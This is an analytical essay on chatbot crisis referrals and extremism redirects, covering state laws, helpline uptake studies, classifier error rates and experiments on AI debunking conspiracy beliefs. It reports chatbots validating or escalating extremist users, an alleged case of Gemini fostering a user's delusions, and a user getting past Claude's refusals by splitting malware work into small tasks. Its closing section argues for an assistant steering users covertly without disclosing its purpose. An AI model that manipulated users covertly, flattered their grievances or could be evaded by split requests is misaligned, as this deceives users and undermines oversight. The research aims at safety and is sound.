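California and New York now require some chatbot operators to refer users to crisis services. California's law, SB 243, requires operators of "companion chatbots" to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers these users to a service such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line. Operators must publish the details on their website, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Anthropic has published such a protocol for Claude.

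New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators of an "AI companion" to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to provide a notice that refers the user to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Operators that break it risk penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*).

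It is less clear whether these laws cover general-purpose assistants. New York's law applies to systems that simulate a sustained human relationship. It excludes those that people use primarily for efficiency, research or technical help, according to EACCNY, a business association. ChatGPT may not be exempt, because some people use it as a friend. A 2025 draft of the Californian law defined a companion chatbot as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which arguably describes most assistants, though the California Legislature may have changed the wording before passing the bill. The laws will probably affect companion apps most, because those apps seldom give referrals, while the big assistants already do in most cases.

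Both duties concern suicide and self-harm. If a user praised a terrorist attack, neither duty would require the company to refer them to an organisation that helps people leave extremist movements.

California will also produce the first official statistics on these redirects. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they issued a crisis referral, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention must post data from the reports online, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Like ad impressions, these counts will show how often companies offered help, but companies won't have to report how many users accepted it. A company could double its count by making its classifier more sensitive, even if no more users reached a helpline.

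### Do users contact the helpline?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could presumably count how often users tap their banners. Moonshot and Facebook published the equivalent figures for extremist searches, and Google's researchers did so for CSAM searches. For assistants, the best available evidence is what users report.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had used an AI system, usually ChatGPT, during a mental health crisis. The researchers recruited participants in May and June 2025 through Mental Health America, a nonprofit, and asked each to describe one memorable occasion and what they did afterwards. No one reported contacting a helpline, not even those whose chatbot had repeatedly told them to. One person became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep.

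This doesn't show that referrals never work. Even if one user in 50 contacted a helpline, about a third of groups of 53 users would include nobody who had. Not everyone in the survey received a referral, and only four people described active suicidal thoughts, so a helpline may not have been the obvious choice for many respondents. More than half had never tried a helpline. The survey also attracted people who were largely satisfied with using AI in a crisis, and they may be less inclined than others to look for help elsewhere.

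Uncertainty about uptake matters at ChatGPT's scale. If ChatGPT showed one helpline message to each of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate, the messages would lead to about 500 contacts a week at the rate of Facebook's prompt (4.3 conversations per 10,000 showings), or 24,000 at a rate of one in 50. The higher number might overwhelm some helplines. Google has promised $30 million over three years to help hotlines expand, but without uptake figures neither the companies nor the helplines can say how much extra capacity the redirects need.

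Many people in the survey did act on the conversation in other ways. Some 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Ajmani and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of these people might have done the same without the chatbot. Still, counting only helpline calls would have made the redirects look like a complete failure and missed the 60% who took one of these steps.

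The reasons people gave for turning to AI partly explain why they didn't call a helpline. About a third said that no professional or friend was available at the time, a third feared that other people would judge them, and a quarter did not want to be a burden. A helpline solves the problem of availability, but calling one still means talking to a person, which may be what the user chose a chatbot to avoid.

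Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six users and ten mental health professionals for *Beyond the Single Turn* and heard further objections. One user avoided 988, the American crisis line, because she feared it would trace her location or the police would come to her door. Her fear has some basis, since hotlines can involve the police when they believe someone is in imminent danger. A man felt infantilised when the assistant told him to see a doctor, because he already knew that doctors existed. But another user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, said ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help and wished he had listened sooner.

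The professionals favoured referrals more than the users did, mainly because they did not trust a chatbot to manage a crisis. But they also recognised a drawback, and one said that merely giving someone a number could make it seem that "the AI is hanging up on them". These interviews are good evidence of why a referral might fail, but not of how often it does, because Tang and colleagues interviewed volunteers and drew their examples of refusals largely from complaints in the news and on Reddit.

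How an assistant withdraws also matters to users. Some interviewees found an abrupt refusal shaming, but one had come to prefer it to a gentle change of subject because at least she could tell what was happening. Another user took a question to Gemini after ChatGPT refused it. A company that tracked only its own product might have recorded that user as having given up.

Both groups of researchers recommend making the referral part of the conversation. One professional in Tang and colleagues' study suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would be more likely to use, because even a small choice reminds people that they have some control. Another suggested that the assistant later ask whom the person had called and, if they hadn't called anyone, encourage them to pause and do so then. Ajmani and colleagues propose "bridge conversations", in which the assistant helps the user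 work out whom to contact and what to say. They reason that many people in a crisis want help but aren't yet ready to ask another person for it. This is a reasonable inference from what their participants told them, but they did not test whether such a conversation leads more people to seek help than a banner does.

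## Who makes dangerous requests, and how do they differ from the Redirect Method's audience?

Most people who send an assistant a dangerous-looking message probably mean no harm, but no AI company has published figures on what share do. Those who do mean harm often want a capability, such as working malware, that no video or helpline can replace. By contrast, the searchers Moonshot targeted with the Redirect Method were mainly looking for propaganda, groups or music, so a video could meet some of the same interest.

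### Nine people with the same question

Moonshot's Canadian campaign recorded searches for "How to make a Molotov cocktail". An assistant might get the same question from a teenager curious about a riot on the news, a history student studying how Finnish soldiers fought Soviet tanks in 1939, a journalist checking a police statement, a novelist trying to write a convincing scene, or a fire investigator who needs to know what to look for in the debris. Some people ask only to see whether the assistant will answer. A sympathiser might enjoy the thought of a burning mosque without planning to set fire to one, while someone else may already have chosen a mosque to attack. A person in despair may be thinking of hurting himself.

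The last three are the ones to worry about. The sympathiser might listen to an argument, the arsonist has to be kept from the instructions, and the person in despair needs support. But all nine could type the same words. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's researchers had a model label each request as definitely benign, unclear or definitely malicious. One of their unclear examples is a request for code to get back into one's own account, which would work just as well on someone else's.

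The best figures on how common these groups are concern people in distress. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. These categories overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. There seem to be no comparable estimates for people planning violence, extremist sympathisers, or the students and journalists who ask similar questions.

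Counts of banned accounts don't show why people make dangerous requests. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 but did not break the total down by motive (Anthropic, 2025). The company also bans people for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service, so the total may include people who did nothing worse.

Threat reports describe motives in detail, but only for a few selected cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud, weapons and other misuse, and warns that its cases are the most notable, not typical. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has eight case studies, including three on scams and four on covert influence operations. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity,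 choosing accounts whose activity they knew enough about to classify.

These reports are good evidence of what determined users do, but not of how many there are. A man who asks once how to hurt his ex-wife, gets a refusal and closes the window would probably not appear in any of them, though he may be a better candidate for a redirect than anyone who does.

The same people sometimes make both harmless and harmful requests. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was writing software for a swarm of armed drones, but eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work.

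### What the Redirect Method's audience wanted

Moonshot's *Redirect Method Canada Final Report* (2021) breaks down searches by subject in six cities. Among far-right searches, slogans and symbols such as "1488" and "Sieg Heil" were the largest category in every city, at 34% to 44%. Conspiracy theories made up 14% to 21% and music 11% to 13%. Most of the people searching apparently wanted something to read, watch or listen to.

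The Redirect Method's offer made sense because a playlist is at least the same kind of thing its audience was searching for. Someone looking for an ISIS film can watch a different film about ISIS, and someone curious about a conspiracy theory can watch a video that rebuts it. The substitute was often a poor one, as the very low click-through rate on music searches suggests.

A more worrying minority of searches fell into Moonshot's "Desire to Harm" category. It accounted for 6% to 9% of far-right searches in the four cities where it was among the five largest categories. Among searches related to ISIS and al-Qaeda, the share was 12% in Ottawa, 14% in Montreal, 16% in Toronto and 24% in Vancouver.

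These percentages probably overstate how many people wanted practical help. In Toronto, the phrase "Kill infidels" alone made up 16% of the English searches related to ISIS and al-Qaeda, so it may account for most of the category there. The phrase isn't a request for instructions, and some people who typed it may have wanted to know whether the Quran really says this. Searches for explosives were rarer. Moonshot noted one burst of 14 in Calgary, including "How to make C4".

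Searches for specific texts are clearer evidence of practical interest. Tactical manuals, which give specific instructions for advancing a group's goals, often through violence, drew 938 searches. That was 42% of the searches for jihadist texts and about 6% of all searches in that half of the campaign. So the Redirect Method did reach some people who wanted practical instructions, but it had little to offer them except a change of subject. For example, when people asked about Molotov cocktails, its response was a video about violent rhetoric.

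People who want a capability have more reason to go to an assistant than to a search engine. A search engine can only find a manual that already exists, while an assistant can write the code, adapt it to the user's equipment and correct it when it fails. Guru and colleagues found that 574 of the 832 accounts they studied (69%) had used AI to develop capabilities for an attack, and nearly all of those had worked on malware.

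The contrast with the Redirect Method's audience is starker in the weapons cases. Anthropic reports that a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. A helpline would probably have had little to offer these engineers.

A redirect can sometimes address the reason for a request even when it cannot satisfy the request. A teenager who asks how to knock a rival offline may want to get even, and an employee who asks how to poison his manager may have just been humiliated at work. Moonshot took this approach in Ontario and Quebec, where its advertisements for counselling addressed anger, isolation and uncertainty. According to Moonshot, its YouTube advertisements there about feeling under attack had the highest average view rate, at 16.5%. These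 advertisements told viewers they were not alone and offered a chance to learn how to avoid violence.

This approach depends on the person having a grievance or other trouble that a counsellor could help with. It offers much less to someone who writes malware for money or missile software for an armed group.

### How far a safer resource can help

The table lists what people may want from each kind of request. For self-harm, CSAM and cybercrime, the last column draws on the surveys, interviews and click-through rates from earlier redirects. For weapons and planned attacks, that column is a judgement, because no one has measured how such users respond to an offer of help.

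| Request | What the person may want | Does a safer resource meet any of that? | Might the person welcome it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Relief, company, or a means of self-harm | Yes, for relief and company | Often, though some fear judgement or the police |
| Violent extremism: ideas | Propaganda, explanations, friends, status | Partly, through other content or a counsellor | Sometimes, especially if the person is lonely or has doubts |
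| Violent extremism: an attack | Instructions, or information about a target | Not the request, but perhaps the grievance behind it | Rarely, unless the person is still undecided |
| CSAM | Sexual images of children, or help to stop looking for them | Only the wish to stop | Sometimes, but fear of the police deters many |
| Cybercrime | Malware, stolen data, money, or revenge on a rival | Legal uses of the same skills may suit a novice | Some beginners might, but professional criminals seldom |
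| Weapons | Designs, software or materials, and sometimes protection | Only if the motive is fear or curiosity | Rarely, except for someone who is frightened |

Self-harm is the most favourable case for redirection because someone who asks for a means of suicide often also wants the pain to end in some other way, and a counsellor can help with that. This makes the helpline banner a misleading model for other requests. A company that found the banner effective would learn little about people looking for a weapon, because the finding would come from people who are already partly looking for help.

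The weapons row also includes people who want to feel safe. A woman who asks how to make a weapon because her former partner is following her has a problem that a domestic violence service understands better than an assistant does. If the assistant treats her as a potential attacker, it may fail to refer her to such a service, which is the most useful help it could offer.

For people with a legitimate professional need, the best redirect may lead them towards the capability they asked for. Anthropic, for example, has a verification programme that lets defenders keep using its models for some cybersecurity work that attackers also do. A novelist usually needs much less, because a scene has to be convincing but the device in it doesn't have to work. An answer without the operational details may serve her just as well, but a fire investigator might find it useless.

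### What a conversation reveals

Moonshot concedes that a Google search does not establish what a person intends, so it selects people only by what they search for. An assistant has more evidence of a user's intent.

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. By itself this is a sensible safety question, but it looks more worrying if he wrote ten minutes earlier that his flatmate deserves to suffer, and more urgent if he says he has just spilled two bottles in a small bathroom. His next question can also indicate his intent. Someone worried about an accident will probably ask about opening windows, while someone planning to hurt his flatmate may ask whether a doctor would notice.

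The relevant history may be in another conversation, so OpenAI introduced short safety summaries. In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken note about an earlier threat could make an innocent question look sinister. But OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

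Users can also say why they want something. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests whether models adjust to the stated purpose, using 115 sets of prompts. Each set asks for the same task with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. The model that wrote the ambiguous versions often made them too malicious or too innocent, so a second model checked each prompt, and the researchers discarded any set that still failed after revision.

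Such a test can show whether an assistant responds to a stated purpose, but the purpose stated in the test is always true, and real users can lie about theirs. One person in Anthropic's report presented himself as a manufacturer in the American defence sector while he worked on a system for intercepting torpedoes. Anthropic believes he was connected to a Chinese manufacturer that hoped to supply the Chinese navy.

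The same problem affects explanations that come after a refusal. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests assistants on conversations in which a harmless user makes a request that sounds harmful and does not get help. In one condition the user then explains the harmless purpose, and in the other the user only objects, rephrases the request or says nothing of substance. The comparison makes sense because only the explanation gives the assistant new information, but a malicious user can offer the same explanation. An assistant, unlike an advertisement, can ask further questions, and a false story is harder to keep up over twenty messages than over one, though a careful liar could do it.

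### What stays hidden

People can also conceal a project by dividing it into smaller requests. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who was building malware and phishing pages to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests. Its safeguards worked less consistently when he broke the job into small, innocent-looking web development tasks and spread them over later sessions.

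Other people divide their work between AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of an operation. A company that examined every message on its own service could still miss most of the plan.

Even a long chat history does not always show what a person intends. Anthropic investigated a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on bird flu and how it adapts to mammals. Such research can help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early, but it can also help someone make one. The researcher had hidden his location and identity, and Anthropic banned the account, but it does not claim that he or the other biologists in its report intended harm. It adds that scientists in a secret weapons programme may not know what their work is for, as happened in the Soviet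 Union.

Anthropic concludes that users who openly state a wish to do harm are often not very sophisticated. This makes stated intent less useful for preventing weapons development but more useful for redirects, because the people who reveal the most are likely to be impulsive, inexperienced or in distress, and they also have the most to gain from talking to somebody else. Skilled attackers are harder to detect, but a redirect would probably have had no effect on them anyway.

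A user can also form a dangerous intention during a conversation. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes a lawsuit by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2025. He had been using Gemini for travel plans and help with writing. According to the lawsuit, Gemini told him it was conscious and in love with him, persuaded him that federal agents were watching him, and sent him to Miami's airport to destroy a truck and any witnesses. No truck appeared. Google says the conversations were part of a long role-play.

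These are allegations, and one case can't show how often this happens. But if the family's account is right, Moonshot would have had little chance of finding him through its keywords, since nobody had recruited him and he had not been radicalised on extremist forums. All the warning signs would have been in his conversation with the assistant, which was supposed to detect them but would have produced many of them itself.

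### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good classifier produces mostly false positives when it looks for something rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of an assistant's 1,000,000 conversations involve a person who is truly at risk. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would produce 90 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
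|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 5,000 | about 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 994,900 | about 994,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of about 5,090 flags, or 1.8%, are correct. In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that involve real risk, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, the proportion of correct flags is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first.

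The classifier's flags would be right more often if the risk were more common or if there were fewer false alarms. If the risk were 15 times as common, at 0.15% of conversations, about 21% of its flags would be right. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, so flags for suicide may be considerably more reliable than flags for terrorism. For half the flags to be right at the original level of risk, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless conversation in 11,000, instead of 1 in 200.

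A company could get closer to that rate by flagging only the most blatant messages, but it would miss more people in danger. In its work on distress, OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the relevant conversations, and it compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

A second check can remove many of the wrong flags. If a reviewer as accurate as the classifier looked at all 5,090 flagged conversations, 81 correct flags and 25 wrong ones would remain, so 76% would be right. However, the reviewer would read about 57 conversations for every person at risk among them and miss nine of the 90. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer and the classifier make unrelated mistakes, but a realistic short story about a school shooting might fool both.

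### Why a banner can tolerate errors and a ban cannot

Suppose the company shows a helpline banner in all 5,090 conversations. If each of the 5,000 people who don't need it takes two seconds to dismiss it, they lose less than three hours in total. Even if only one in 50 of the 90 people at risk (about two people) contacted the helpline, most of us would consider that worthwhile. More generally, the banner is worthwhile if, on average, it helps a person at risk more than 56 times as much as it bothers a person who isn't.

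Showing Anthropic's banner to someone by mistake does little harm, since Anthropic says that whether users act on it has no consequences for their account. Some people who seem to get the banner by mistake are meant to see it. Anthropic designed its detection system to pick up people who ask how to help somebody else in distress, and they may well want the helpline number.

If the company bans all 5,090 accounts, it shuts out 5,000 harmless people, some of whom may lose access to months of work, to remove the other 90. Those 90 may also come back. The operator of one service that gave biologists covert access to Claude returned within days of Anthropic's ban. And if the risk was suicide, a ban would cut a person off from an assistant that could point them to help.

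This is why OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a slower process for violence. People may discuss violence for fictional, historical, political or personal reasons, and automated systems can miss the difference. Trained staff therefore assess a flagged account in context, and users can appeal against a ban. Anthropic received 35,000 appeals in the half-year in which it banned 690,000 accounts, or about one for every 20 bans. Appeals are only a rough guide to how often a company bans someone by mistake, because rightly banned users can appeal and wrongly banned users can switch to another assistant instead.

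### What a misplaced redirect costs

A redirect burdens the user more when it replaces the answer than when it accompanies it. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose and gets both the answer and a helpline number loses very little. If she gets only the helpline number, she has to look for the answer elsewhere, perhaps while a patient waits.

People who repeatedly see the banner by mistake also learn to ignore it. A crime novelist who sees it every evening might even stop telling the assistant what she is working on, and the assistant would then have less context for judging her questions.

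A redirect for extremism implies an accusation, unlike a suicide helpline. Most people can forgive being offered a helpline they don't need, but being taken for a potential terrorist is insulting, and it may frighten people who already have reason to fear the police. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder are horrified by unwanted thoughts of hurting others. A message that treats these thoughts as a plan could make the thoughts worse and discourage the person from ever mentioning them to a doctor.

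If an assistant relied on signals like those in Moonshot's Canadian campaign, Muslims and Arabic speakers would probably receive more than their share of unwarranted warnings. In Toronto, one Muslim preacher's name made up 35% of the English searches related to ISIS and al-Qaeda. In Vancouver, the Arabic for "Islamic State news" made up 54% of the Arabic ones. Many people who follow a preacher have no interest in terrorism, and somebody with relatives in Iraq or Syria has an obvious reason to look for news of the group.

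Wording can reduce the insult. Facebook's prompt warned people about their search terms without assuming why they had typed them. An assistant could similarly mention a confidential service for anyone worried about themselves or someone else. The historian can ignore that message without having to prove his profession.

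## Can the assistant deliver the counter-message itself?

In experiments, talking with an assistant has made people less confident in false beliefs, including antisemitic ones. But the participants were survey volunteers, and nobody seems to have shown that the same conversations work on people drawn to violence. Unlike a search advertiser, an assistant can respond to a user's grievance directly in its next reply. Products differ a great deal in how well they do this. In one set of tests, some chatbots argued with extremist users, while others gradually began to agree with them.

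### Experiments on dialogue and belief

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether an AI could talk people out of a conspiracy theory. Participants described a theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo argued against those reasons over several exchanges, and participants rated their confidence again. According to Nieman Lab, the study involved 2,190 Americans, belief fell by 20% on average, and the drop had not faded two months later. These results challenge psychologists' frequent assumption that facts cannot change believers' minds because they want the theory to be true.

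Antisemitic theories should be harder to shift because many are centuries old and bound up with religion, identity and prejudice. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. They randomly assigned each person to talk with Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it tried to debunk the belief, to talk with Claude about working from home, or only to read a statement that the belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. ADL, Moonshot's partner in the 2019 campaign, says it supported the research (ADL, 2025).

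The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the chat about working from home and by 9.3 points more than the bare statement. The comparison with the statement is more useful because a cautious company might show something like a short warning instead of an argument. It also makes it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because people who read the statement also knew what the researchers thought of their belief but changed their minds much less.

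This is a large effect for one conversation, but the average participant still believed the theory afterwards. Confidence in the debunking group fell from 82 to 67, and had risen only to 70 when 896 of the participants answered again about five weeks later. The control group had also become less sure by then, and Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the original effect remained.

Debunking a theory about Jews did not change how participants overall felt about Jews, but it did improve the feelings of the 266 who had started with an unfavourable view. Their ratings, which initially averaged roughly 29 out of 100, rose by 7.3 points more than those of similar people in the control group. A month later, a simple comparison of the groups no longer showed a significant difference in these ratings, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

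The conversation was somewhat less effective at changing the beliefs of the most conspiratorial and antisemitic participants. It still did better than the Nigerian celebrity videos, which had no detectable effect on the more hateful users. This suggests that a tailored argument may persuade some hostile people whom a video would not.

### Why the conversations work

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested which part of the conversation changes people's minds. In two experiments with 2,193 American adults, they altered one feature at a time. They had the model write replies half as long, or inform people without trying to persuade them. They told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. The effect persisted through all these changes, and shrank substantially only when the researchers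 told the model to persuade without using facts or arguments.

It also persisted when they replaced the whole conversation with a single message that answered what the participant had written. A chatbot's persuasiveness therefore seems to depend less on the back-and-forth than on addressing the person's own reasons, which a playlist can't do. Rabb and colleagues found that 60% of the claims people made in arguing for the "Great Replacement" came from only one participant each. Moonshot made playlists on that theory in Canada, but no set of videos could have anticipated all those arguments. This may be why its closer tailoring made so little difference, since Moonshot could match a video to the topic of a search but not to the searcher's reasons.

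If the approach works mainly by presenting facts, it should be weakest where the trouble isn't a factual mistake. Evidence can contradict the claim that a Jewish family runs the banks, but a man who is lonely and blames women for it may have few of his facts wrong. A well-sourced rebuttal would not address what is troubling him, or many of the Canadian counsellors' clients.

The participants are the other reason for caution. Both groups of researchers recruited ordinary adults online, and in *Just the Facts* more than half had a university degree. Participants could choose any conspiracy theory they found compelling, and most people who doubt the official account of an assassination will never hurt anyone. The participants had also signed up for a study, whereas an angry user can close the window after the first disagreement.

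Researchers have started to ask about violence directly. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports an experiment with American adults recruited after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Participants were randomly assigned to discuss their beliefs about the assassination with Gemini, read fixed information, or chat about something irrelevant. The survey included four questions on support for political violence, because a conspiracy theory about an assassination might increase it. Support for violence is closer to what a programme against extremism needs to know, but the sample again came from the general public.

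### How chatbots answer extremist users

In the debunking experiments, the researchers instructed the model to argue. An assistant in ordinary use has no such instruction and might be more likely to agree with the user. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, tested this for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) with a grant from the AI Security Institute. Two analysts posed as users interested in antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant ideas. Depending on the conversation, the user was merely curious, already convinced, or considering action. The analysts began each conversation with the same two prompts and then improvised, up to a limit of ten prompts.

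They collected 1,800 replies from ten chatbots and sorted them by type. The most protective type was "active intervention", in which the chatbot refuted the user's claim or set a boundary, sometimes adding detailed guidance or sources of support. "Rebuttal" offered other points of view without taking a side, while "deflection" and "disengagement" avoided the subject. "Uncritical validation" accepted the user's framing, and "active encouragement or escalation" built on it. The analysts also scored each reply for risk from 1 (none) to 5 (critical) and counted scores of 4 or above as higher-risk.

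| Chatbot | Kind | Average risk | Higher-risk replies, out of 180 | Uncritical validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Assistant | 1.1 | 0 | 3–7% |
| Grok 4 | Assistant | 1.3 | 2 | 3–7% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Assistant | 1.4 | 0 | 3–7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Assistant | 1.4 | 2 | 3–7% |
| Llama, through Meta AI | Assistant | 1.8 | 3 | 19% |
| Gemini 3 | Assistant | 1.9 | 14 | 24% |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 | 21% |
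| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 | 43% |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 | 49% |
| Arya | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 | 16% |

Arya belongs to Gab, a social network with many far-right users. It scored low on validation only because 76% of its replies went further and encouraged or escalated the user's views. It told one user who feared migrant crime to "Arm your household now", according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*. Dukić and colleagues say none of the chatbots encouraged violence, though advice to buy guns and form a patrol comes close to encouraging it.

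About one in 30 replies from the other nine chatbots was higher-risk, and their average risk rose from 1.6 in the first reply to 2.1 in the tenth. Nomi's rose by 1.5 points. In one conversation, Nomi started by rejecting the user's misogyny and ended by saying, "I will no longer defend feminism." Claude's average did not rise, and Dukić and colleagues credit Claude with recognising where conversations were heading and suggesting that users talk to people they trusted.

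The most worrying result for redirects is that the chatbots were least likely to offer guidance or support to the user who most needed it. Excluding Arya, interventions with guidance or support made up 45% of replies to the curious user but only 36% of replies to the user considering action. Interventions without guidance or support were more common for the user considering action, so the chatbots pushed back about as often overall.

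The comparison between companions and assistants is less reliable. The researchers tested only three companions and set them up as "edgy", loyal and non-judgemental friends, which may have encouraged some of the agreement they found. The study also measured only the chatbots' replies, not their effect on users. Claude's low score shows that a chatbot can keep disagreeing for ten turns, but a real user might stop listening sooner.

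The Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark tests 11 chatbots in a similar way, with an AI system playing the vulnerable user. Windeler and Rice explain that the opening messages draw on research into real extremist activity, and that a panel including people who work with those leaving extremist movements checks their realism. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), Mackenzie Rice, who helped develop the benchmark, describes two kinds of conversation. When the user is looking for information, the chatbot has to detect risks that should lead it to refuse or withhold part of the answer. When the user is airing a grievance, the chatbot has to avoid escalating it or the ideology behind it.

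Testing these separately makes sense because a chatbot might withhold dangerous information and still flatter a user's resentments. Scoring them is harder. Avoiding ideological escalation is the most basic of the benchmark's three sets of criteria, but Rice told Jankowicz that experts disagreed about what harm looks like this early in the process. A chatbot therefore fails a conversation only when most judges fail it, so a reply can pass even if a large minority consider it dangerous. That may be unavoidable, because failing every reply that worried anyone would give companies a reason to make their assistants refuse to discuss immigration or religion at all.

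Assistants have done poorly on a separate kind of test, which measures whether they give practical help with attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of ten popular chatbots were willing to help. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five of more than 130 models failed, although a single complete answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail. Arguing well against an ideology achieves little if the assistant then gives the user what he needs to act on that ideology.

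### Keeping up the contact

Some people who work in prevention argue that a chatbot could do more than debunk a claim once. Blasiak argues that someone in the early stages of radicalisation is often ambivalent or afraid of stigma, so the interest that made them click on an advertisement soon fades. A chatbot could keep that interest alive until the person is ready to meet a counsellor. There is some evidence that mental health chatbots using cognitive behavioural therapy encourage people to seek help offline, but the idea remains largely untested in work against extremism.

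The finding that one tailored message works about as well as a conversation doesn't refute this argument. Costello and colleagues measured belief straight after a single session, while Blasiak is asking whether a person comes back and eventually trusts somebody enough to ask for help. An assistant may be able to dispute a false claim in one reply, but getting a frightened or resentful person to a counsellor could take much longer, and there is no comparable evidence that an assistant can do it.

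One objection is that contact helps only if the chatbot keeps disagreeing. A product that people return to every night is likely to be warm and accommodating. Companion chatbots, which are built for ongoing relationships, were more likely than most assistants to agree with extremist users. Dukić and colleagues cite a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor in 2021 after a long relationship with a "girlfriend" on Replika. The chatbot did not explicitly advocate terrorism, but it affirmed his fantasy until he saw the killing as a moral act.

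However, a chatbot can apparently sympathize with a user without agreeing with him, for example by saying it is sorry he lost his job without accepting that immigrants took it. In ISD's tests, ChatGPT acknowledged the user's feelings in 43% of its replies and gave no higher-risk answers, while Gemini acknowledged them in only 14% and gave 14 higher-risk answers. Doing so for months is harder, and a ten-turn test provides little evidence about whether a chatbot can.

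Chatbots also lack the standing of a former extremist. Jigsaw chose defectors for its playlists partly for that standing, and a defector's message did best in the experiment by Bélanger and colleagues. In the debunking research, though, the messenger seems to matter less. Rabb and colleagues note that the AI's effect persists when participants believe they are talking to a human expert, which suggests that it depends little on any special trust in machines. Costello and colleagues think that people might do as well as the AI if they had the same evidence.

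Both findings could be right, because they concern different kinds of claim. Anyone with the relevant records can show that a story about 9/11 is false, but only someone who has left a neo-Nazi group can say from experience what happened when he told his friends, or how he found work with a swastika on his neck. An assistant can pass on such accounts but can't truthfully offer one of its own, so it has good reason to introduce people to organisations such as Life After Hate, which employ people who can.

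Dependence is the least understood of the risks. Blasiak says there is still little evidence on how long-term conversations with a chatbot affect people's trust in human support. A lonely man who can complain to an assistant every evening may feel less need to ring a counsellor, and the assistant would then have replaced the human support it was supposed to lead him to. Talking to the assistant could equally prompt him to ring, as it may have done for some of the people in Ajmani and colleagues' survey who went on to seek professional care.

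The practitioners in Blasiak's workshops all agreed that a chatbot should help people form human relationships and never replace them. They agreed less on how it should do so, because their field has no shared threshold for when to step in or escalate a case. German practitioners described movements that vary by region, with looser online networks in some western regions and older local groups in the east. A chatbot's developer would have to choose a threshold on behalf of all these practitioners. Blasiak would restrict chatbots to low-risk, early-stage cases. Dukić and colleagues similarly see a role for using them to calm conversations and point people to support, with human supervision and outside evaluation.

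### May an assistant steer people covertly?

One of the Redirect Method's advertisements read, "Threats to your identity. Should you be worried?" Like the pilot's advertisements, it could pass for an invitation from the searcher's own side. An assistant could similarly pose as a sympathetic listener and raise doubts without ever admitting that it had planned to.

There is a serious case for letting the assistant steer users without explaining its purpose. The people who most need to hear another view may be the quickest to leave when they learn that someone wants to change their minds. Counsellors who hope to change a client's politics don't usually say so at the start. Every assistant also influences its users in some direction. Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, found that the most widely used chatbots all nudge people away from extreme positions,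 and presumably few users have noticed. If a well-chosen question about a man's daughter made him abandon an attack, it would seem perverse to object that the assistant hadn't explained why it asked.

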